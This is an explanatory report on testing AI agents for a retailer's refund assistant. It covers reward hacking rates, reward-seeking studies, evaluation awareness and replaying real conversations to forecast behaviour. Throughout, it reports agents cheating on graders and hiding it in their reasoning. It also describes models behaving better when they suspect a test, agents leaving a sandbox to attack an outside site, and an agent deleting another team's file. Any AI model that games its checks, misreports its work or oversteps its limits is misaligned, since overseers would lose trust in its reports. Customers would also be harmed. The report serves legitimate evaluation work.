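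A test of a few hundred questions will still miss rare habits. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 0.1% of the old version's answers and the new version uses it 175% more often. In 500 test answers, the retailer would expect to see it about once or not at all with either version. Over a month with 50,000 answers, the count would rise from 50 to about 138. The retailer should therefore start moving some traffic to the new version early in the notice period, while it can still switch back to the old snapshot.

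## Testing whether an agent does the task or exploits the scoring

The flattery and the goblins both appeared in ChatGPT's text, where users could see them. An agent, a model that carries out several steps with tools, can also take wrong actions that may not show in its messages. The retailer's assistant works as an agent when it looks up an order, issues a refund and closes the ticket.

If a retailer scores an AI agent that handles refunds on how many tickets it closes, the agent can close tickets without sending the refunds, just as a coding agent can write code that works only on the tests it has to pass.

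Reinforcement learning rewards any attempt that passes, even if the agent cheated. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of attempts at a task and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Cheats then make up about 5% of the passing attempts, so training will make cheating more common. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, cheats would make up only 1.1%. Cheating should therefore spread fastest on tasks the model finds hard. In line with this, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites evidence that some models that don't cheat on the standard version of a task start to cheat on a harder one.

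Much of this behaviour comes from training with automatic graders rather than human ratings. Products combine both kinds of training, so a customer could receive a warm, convincing message about a refund that doesn't exist.

RLHF can also make the problem harder to find. Rogero describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat in training became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A retailer that tested such a model only by chatting with it would miss the fault.

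### How often agents cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested in 2025 whether instructions prevent cheating, and none came close to stopping it. In the results that Rogero reproduces, cheating occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer probably intended. Rogero gives no sample sizes, but the round figures would fit 20 runs per prompt, in which case all these differences could be due to chance.

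A year later, cheating disrupted METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. METR did not publish a percentage, but it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

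The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A buyer who sees a high score for an agent should therefore ask how the tester treated cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

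The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts any attempt to go outside those limits or break an explicit rule as cheating. A monitoring model read the full record of each run. Because it may have missed some attempts, AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

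All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model went outside AISI's systems trying to reach the test infrastructure and triggered a security alert, but did no damage.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. The retailer therefore can't rely on its assistant to report which refunds broke the rules.

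The security company Gray Swan tests agents on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

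In the December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### How much a low rate proves

For a share p of n independent runs, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

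GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives an interval of 11.3% to 17.5%, so AISI's results do not show that it cheats more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI also ran Mythos Preview 475 times, the interval for that model is 5.7% to 10.6%, which is clearly lower.

Repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike, so they give less evidence than as many independent runs. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, about as wide as 150 independent runs would produce. At that sample size, Astra's 0.8% has an interval of roughly 0.2% to 3.9%. The difference between Astra and Fable 5.2 could therefore be chance, but both differ from Gemini 3.8 Flash by more than chance could explain.

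Runs are even less independent when agents can communicate. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, the exploit spread within 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter reported the cheating. Another 100 agents might have cheated far more or not at all, depending on whether one of them found the flaw.

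Even with these intervals, rates from different tests are not comparable. AISI counts attempts on tasks that require hacking, while Gray Swan averages over everyday scenarios, some of which have no rule about hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model in METR's test but the second-highest of five in AISI's. Detection also differs between tests, and the US standards agency NIST describes its own figures as what its current review tool detected and warns against treating them as absolute claims about a model.

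Test results also differ on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, with exceptions for one developer's models in each, and a third with the opposite result. A retailer can't assume that a newer or more expensive model will cheat less.

Some behaviour that spoils a test may be harmless at work. The coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark, and the model classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution. A business might be happy for an agent to reuse a published fix, but doing so makes the benchmark score a poor guide to how the agent handles problems with no published fix. It is plainly harmful for an agent to overstate its success or weaken the checks on its work. Rogero also cites an analysis by the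 research group Transluce that looked for this behaviour in real coding sessions and found severe cases in nearly 2% of them.

### Whether a model follows its developer or its grader

An agent may avoid cheating because it is trying to do what its developer wants, or because it has learned that its grader penalises cheating. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, introduces a way to tell these motives apart.

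The study calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, explains that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, while a reward-seeker can behave impeccably if it expects good behaviour to score well.

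The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers X and OpenAI's leadership prefers Y, and the other learned the reverse. Both then did the same tasks. The measure is

grader gap = rate of X when the grader prefers X − rate of X when the grader prefers Y

A large positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents had to include the leadership's opposing preference because, if they mentioned only that the grader likes a certain coding style, the model might infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because a model could imitate the description.

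Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained another version to reward hack. That version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

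The researchers then tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a run that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. On harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not complete the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

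| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before the team trained it on any documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards completion did not create the dishonesty. Changing its belief about the grader was enough to lower the rate to 9%. Someone who tested only the copy with the changed belief would have considered the model mostly honest.

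A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, gave similar results. But these were unfinished models without safety training, and the study covers mainly coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents made the grader's preferences more persuasive. The results show that this kind of training can make a model more reward-seeking, but they don't measure reward-seeking in the released o3 or in any model the retailer could buy.

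### Better intentions or better guesses

If the vendor's next model cheats in 1% of test runs instead of 10%, it may have become more inclined to do the work as intended, or better at predicting what a tester will catch. METR takes the second possibility seriously and says it could become more concerned if future models show much less visible misbehaviour. It finds Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported it.

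If testers treat a high cheating rate as a fault and a low one as suspicious, no result can count in the model's favor. They need a test whose result would depend on whether the model has better intentions or is just better at guessing when it will be checked. One option is to vary whether the model has reason to expect a check. If it cheats in 1% of runs either way, better intentions become more plausible. If it cheats in 1% of runs when a check seems likely and 15% when it does not, the lower published rate mostly reflects better guesses.

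*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can count how often an agent takes one, without a person or a judging model. Efroni also varies how much information about the shortcut the prompt includes. If warnings reduced only the cheating they described, the model would have learned which actions are forbidden but little about the purpose of the task.

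Developers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the representation affected what the model did, but a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

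Even a model that does not seek reward may behave well in tests for the wrong reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might aim to be deployed, whatever reward it gets. Such a model could pass a test for reward-seeking and still behave differently once deployed.

### What training can fix

The most direct remedy is a grader that is harder to fool. In the earlier example, honest attempts pass 20% of the time and cheats always pass. If the grader catches 90% of cheats, only 10% of them pass, which is below the rate for honest attempts, so cheating becomes less common with training. The grader has to catch more than 80% of cheats for this to happen. On a harder task where honest attempts pass 2% of the time, it would have to catch more than 98%. Training with a grader that is good enough for easy work may therefore still teach an agent to cheat on difficult work.

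Rogero reports broad agreement that stronger test environments reduce cheating, but developers cannot foresee every shortcut, and agents often look for another when one is blocked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently looking for answers.

Developers can also monitor training and penalise the cheating they find, which reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. However, when developers used a monitor of the model's written reasoning as part of the reward, the model could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in that reasoning. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training Sol against its reasoning.

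Penalising a reward-seeking model for cheating may teach it only that this grader checks for cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

Anthropic's 2025 study had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A model that does so is then following instructions, so the training is less likely to teach it to deceive people or ignore their wishes. The aim is to keep cheating from leading to worse behaviour, not to stop the cheating itself. Researchers do not fully understand why the method works, and later experiments found that bad behaviour can return in particular contexts. Anthropic recommends it as one safeguard among several. Faisal mentions Anthropic research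 from August 2026 that again found more serious misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat during training.

### Scoring a hidden outcome

The retailer can't retrain the model, but it can check whether a pass means the assistant did the work. The retailer copies 400 past cases into a test system with dummy payments. Before the test, staff record the correct outcome of each case under the returns policy.

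The visible score is whether the assistant closed the ticket and told the customer that the matter was settled. The hidden score comes from a separate program that the assistant cannot read or change. It checks whether the right amount reached the right customer, whether the policy allowed it, and whether any other order changed. Suppose the results are:

| | Correct hidden outcome | Wrong hidden outcome |
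|---|---|---|
| Visible pass | 328 | 32 |
| Visible fail | 4 | 36 |

The visible pass rate is 90% and the hidden one is 83%. The two scores differ in 36 cases, although comparing only the totals would suggest 28 problem cases. In four of the 36, the assistant sent the correct refund but left the ticket open, which does the customer little harm. In the other 32, or 8% of all cases (95% interval about 6% to 11%), the assistant reported success without achieving it.

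Not all 32 cases are cheating. The payment tool may have failed silently, or the assistant may have misread the policy. Staff should read the full record of each case, because a broken tool needs repair, while an assistant that deliberately closes unresolved tickets needs tighter permissions or a different model. A judging model can help sort the records. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating by coding agents and found that a judging model worked very well in clear cases.

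They also found that hidden test cases added very little. More checks of the same kind may therefore not be worth adding, and the retailer should check something the visible score doesn't, such as the payment record rather than the ticket's status.

Some of the 400 cases should have no permitted solution, such as a request for a refund above the assistant's limit. The correct outcome is that the assistant pays out nothing and passes the case to staff. The visible score should count this handover as a failure, as many ordinary dashboards would, so that the assistant can raise its score by breaking the rule.

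The retailer can also run the cases twice, first with a system prompt that mentions only ticket closure, then with an added line saying that staff will compare refunds with the payment record. If wrong outcomes fall sharply in the second run, the assistant's accuracy depends on whether the prompt mentions a check. Equal rates are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may identify both runs as tests.

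If the two scores never differ in 400 cases, they could still differ in as many as about 0.75% of conversations, or 375 of the retailer's 50,000 a month. Once staff start adjusting the system prompt to improve the hidden score, that score becomes another target, so they should set some cases aside for the final check only.

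## Using tests before release to predict behaviour in use

The retailer's 400 cases show how its assistant handles old requests in a copy of its systems, but the retailer needs to know how the assistant will handle next month's customers. Vendors have the same problem with their own tests. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second figure depends on which harmless requests the testers chose. Few questions about parcels look dangerous, so Beam would not necessarily turn away nearly a fifth of the retailer's customers.

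### Why results may not carry over

Testers look for faults they have already thought of, which is why OpenAI's launch tests missed both the flattery and the goblins. Even a test for the right fault may leave out the kinds of request that trigger it.

Many safety tests also use unusually hard prompts. OpenAI's system cards report results on what it calls Challenging Prompts, taken from real conversations in which a model misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared those results with how often the same faults occurred in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the prompts about hateful content, but produced such content in 38 of every 100,000 replies to users.

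That difference matters more because the two rates did not always rise and fall together. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the test prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ChatGPT fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, every model had a failure rate of zero in the test, so the test could not detect a rise in ChatGPT from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

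Choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them can also make its successor look more reliable than it is. Suppose two models each fail in one conversation in 1,000, but in different conversations. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model would have a failure rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero, although customers would find them equally reliable.

Instructions, tools and the length of a conversation can all differ between a test and real use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more over the life of one ChatGPT model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts the system prompt while a model is in service, which may explain part of that variation. Williams and colleagues also note that models often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly. A test system may never produce such a failure, whereas the retailer's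 order database will sometimes time out. Many tests also consist of a single message, while a customer with a torn box may send ten.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. If tests and real conversations are otherwise alike, the resulting error is

fault rate in use − fault rate in tests = (s_test − s_use) × (f_real − f_test)

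Here s_test is the share of tests that the model classifies as tests, and s_use is the share of real conversations that it misclassifies as tests. Its fault rate is f_test when it classifies a conversation as a test and f_real when it does not.

Suppose the retailer's assistant recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It wrongly promises refunds in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real. The retailer would measure a fault rate of about 1.1% in testing and then see about 9.6% in use. If the assistant made mistakes at the same rate whether or not it thought it was being tested, the test results would still predict the fault rate in use, even if it recognised every test. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often an assistant recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

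The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models which records came from tests, using up to five questions chosen for each model to best bring out its ability. One question was whether the purpose was to obtain useful output or to assess the model.

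The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

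These scores depend partly on details that have nothing to do with testing. In a separate experiment, six models judged one another's conversations, and all six found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the verdicts. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly.

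Developers more often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, using another model to flag remarks about being in a test. The number of flagged remarks can fall even as models get better at recognising tests, so a lower count does not show that a model notices fewer of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

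Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity between paired prompts to get a direction, then measured where other prompts fell along it. At the best layer of each model, this measure separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

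The same models gave no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their answers to the benchmark. The internal score also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. But models mentioned tests more when the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the test side, so the direction has some influence on what they write.

Checking such internal measures is difficult because nobody knows for certain when an ordinary model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using ten probes like those of Heidari and colleagues and two other kinds of method, but none worked reliably. Figures on test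 awareness that a vendor derives from a model's internal activity therefore deserve caution, particularly for individual conversations.

Much of what looks like awareness of being tested may be sensitivity to format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They found that 24 distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. But when the researchers put real requests into benchmark format and test questions into casual language, the scores of two of the better models fell to about 0.5, because those models had been recognising the layout. The retailer can reduce such cues in its own tests by using customers' actual messages, with their misspellings and missing order numbers.

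### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, reports results from a honeypot, an environment that offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the original prompt, but in 7% when an added opening line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell from 57% to 53%.

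This comparison is needed to tell whether a model has better intentions or is just better at guessing when someone is checking. Much of Fable 5.2's good behaviour depended on its guess about whether someone was checking. The evidence is limited because the result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The added line may also have worked as an instruction, since a model told that a benchmark measures its behaviour can infer that the shortcut is not allowed.

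In other results from the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did exploit unintended flaws in the scoring of an ordinary coding task. Its low cheating rate on the honeypots may therefore be partly due to an ability to spot them.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that recognising tests matters for this model. Its audits cover Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers with access to the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a substantive choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures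 and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A buyer can't tell from the 43% whether the model would behave worse in use, or by how much.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the passages where a model reasoned about being in a test. The model's covert misbehaviour then increased. OpenAI accepts that test awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

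Results for open models are weaker. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 of them 200 harmful requests in the original wording and in four others. Of the 140 comparisons with the original wording, 21 showed a statistically significant change in how often a model complied. The largest increase, 30 points, occurred when the prompt told one 7-billion-parameter model that the situation was hypothetical. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. That rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

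Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or deleting statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. A model's remarks about tests may have little to do with how it decides, at least in models of this kind. Recognition was also not consistently related to the other things Nayan and colleagues measured. Of 15 correlations between their different measures of awareness and its effects, only one was significant. A high recognition score is a reason to check whether a model behaves differently in tests, but it cannot replace that check.

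### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation avoids many of the cues that give a test away by starting from conversations that users have already had. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
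2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer is not yet tracking.
4. The developer adds any important discoveries to its list, fixes a grading method for each kind of misbehaviour and counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations and reports how accurate the forecasts were.

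If a customer asked the retailer in March why a refund had not arrived, the new model would write its own reply to that message, but nobody would send it. The method can use conversations with several messages, but it produces only one new reply in each, so it misses faults that develop as a customer responds to the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts.

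The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

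The replays looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.38% of the real ones as tests, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

That comparison had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues its predecessor's. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style survived even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. They compared models from different companies, so the traces may be fainter between two GPT models, but a retailer switching vendors should expect some mismatch.

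### How accurate the forecasts were

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues could compare it with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of harmful content. In 13 cases across three changes of model, the rate of a given kind in ChatGPT rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). When the team included misbehaviour that Challenging Prompts do not cover, simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

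The gap between simulation and Challenging Prompts is smaller than the percentages suggest. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, on which every model had a failure rate of zero. Without those three cases, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. If smaller changes, which are harder to predict, are also counted, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

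Predicting the actual rates proved harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast would correlate well because some faults are always hundreds of times more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

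Williams and colleagues had chosen that simple forecast in advance as a baseline. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but did slightly worse on the team's chosen measure, an average score that penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed counts. Simulation did better in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. The table gives some of its best and worst results.

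| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
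| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows why the method is useful. False statements about tools more than tripled, and someone relying on the previous rate would have had no warning. The last two rows did the most to offset that success, because in both, simulation predicted a large improvement but the fault became more common.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not clearly beat either the previous rates or Challenging Prompts. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the forecasts shown in the table on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These did better than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of harmful content, but the team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmed.

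### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, ChatGPT uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. A user may then trust a figure because it seems to come from a web source. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT from the period.

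A later automated audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1 found the habit, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. This is encouraging evidence that the audit works, but it is limited because it rests on one fairly common fault.

OpenAI had found the habit but still forecast its frequency badly. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the replay environment. The original forecast had used GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing it with this replay showed how much the change in conversations mattered.

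Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. Readers can't tell whether the fix improves the forecasts until OpenAI publishes results for later models.

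Conversations also change over time. The team sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but later analysis suggested that the most recent conversations might have worked better. If the retailer replayed September's conversations, few would be about the unwanted Christmas presents that customers return in January.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each action can affect the next. If the new version of the retailer's assistant looks up a different order, the old conversation does not contain the result. With live access to the retailer's systems, the assistant could look up that order, but it might also issue real refunds during the test.

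Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI's employees had run in Codex. The simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judging model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

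A simulation that a judge mistakes for real use may still give an inaccurate forecast. Replays of GPT-5.4's own sessions produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, but for GPT-5.5 the study gives only predictions, with no outcomes to compare them with. The retailer's tools are much simpler than a programmer's, so the test system from the 400 cases would cover most of what the assistant needs if it were loaded with the order database as it stood when the customer wrote.

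### What the forecasts leave out for businesses

The main forecasts exclude most business use. OpenAI left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. It also left out conversations with attached files and those of users who do not let it use their data to improve its models. The 1.3 million conversations therefore include none from a product like the retailer's assistant, which runs through the API and receives photographs from customers.

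The rate of 206.8 false statements about tools per 100,000 replies therefore does not mean that the retailer should expect about 100 a month from 50,000 conversations. Its assistant uses a tool in nearly every conversation, which could make the rate much higher, while its narrow range of tasks could make it lower. The categories do not match the retailer's needs either. OpenAI counts an invented fact only when the model's reasoning indicates that the fact is untrue, so the figures would omit a wrong returns deadline if the reasoning gave no sign of the error.

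Businesses and independent testers without access to a vendor's conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

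The resulting rates differed from those in ChatGPT by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, its predictions were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough for a business to choose a model based on one kind of misbehaviour.

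Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the increase could have been due to chance.

An independent tester could use this method to run models from several vendors on the same 100,000 conversations, estimate roughly which faults are common in each model, and question any vendor whose published rates look far too low. However, the team checked the method only on OpenAI's models, and WildChat's old conversations with ChatGPT may suit those models better than other vendors' models. The conversations also include little use of the tools found in current products.

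The retailer is better placed than an independent tester to predict how a model will behave in use, because it has its customers' conversations. If its privacy terms allow it, the retailer can replay a random sample of these conversations with a new model version and its own system prompt, then have staff or a judging model grade the replies against its returns policy.

The retailer should also replay the current version, because it already knows how often that version makes mistakes in use. Suppose the current version wrongly promises a refund in 0.8% of real replies but only 0.4% of replayed ones, so the replay shows half the real rate. If the new version makes the mistake in 0.6% of replayed replies, the retailer should expect about 1.2% in use, and should not treat 0.6% as an improvement on 0.8%. This correction assumes that the replay understates both versions' rates by the same factor.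 The retailer can check that only by applying the same grading to real conversations after the switch.

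## Running a trial and monitoring the system after launch

The retailer can use a replay to estimate how often a new version will go wrong, but not to predict how customers will react to it or what it will do when the order database is slow. To find out, the retailer needs a trial that starts with old conversations and then gradually exposes live customers to the assistant.

### Preparing the cases

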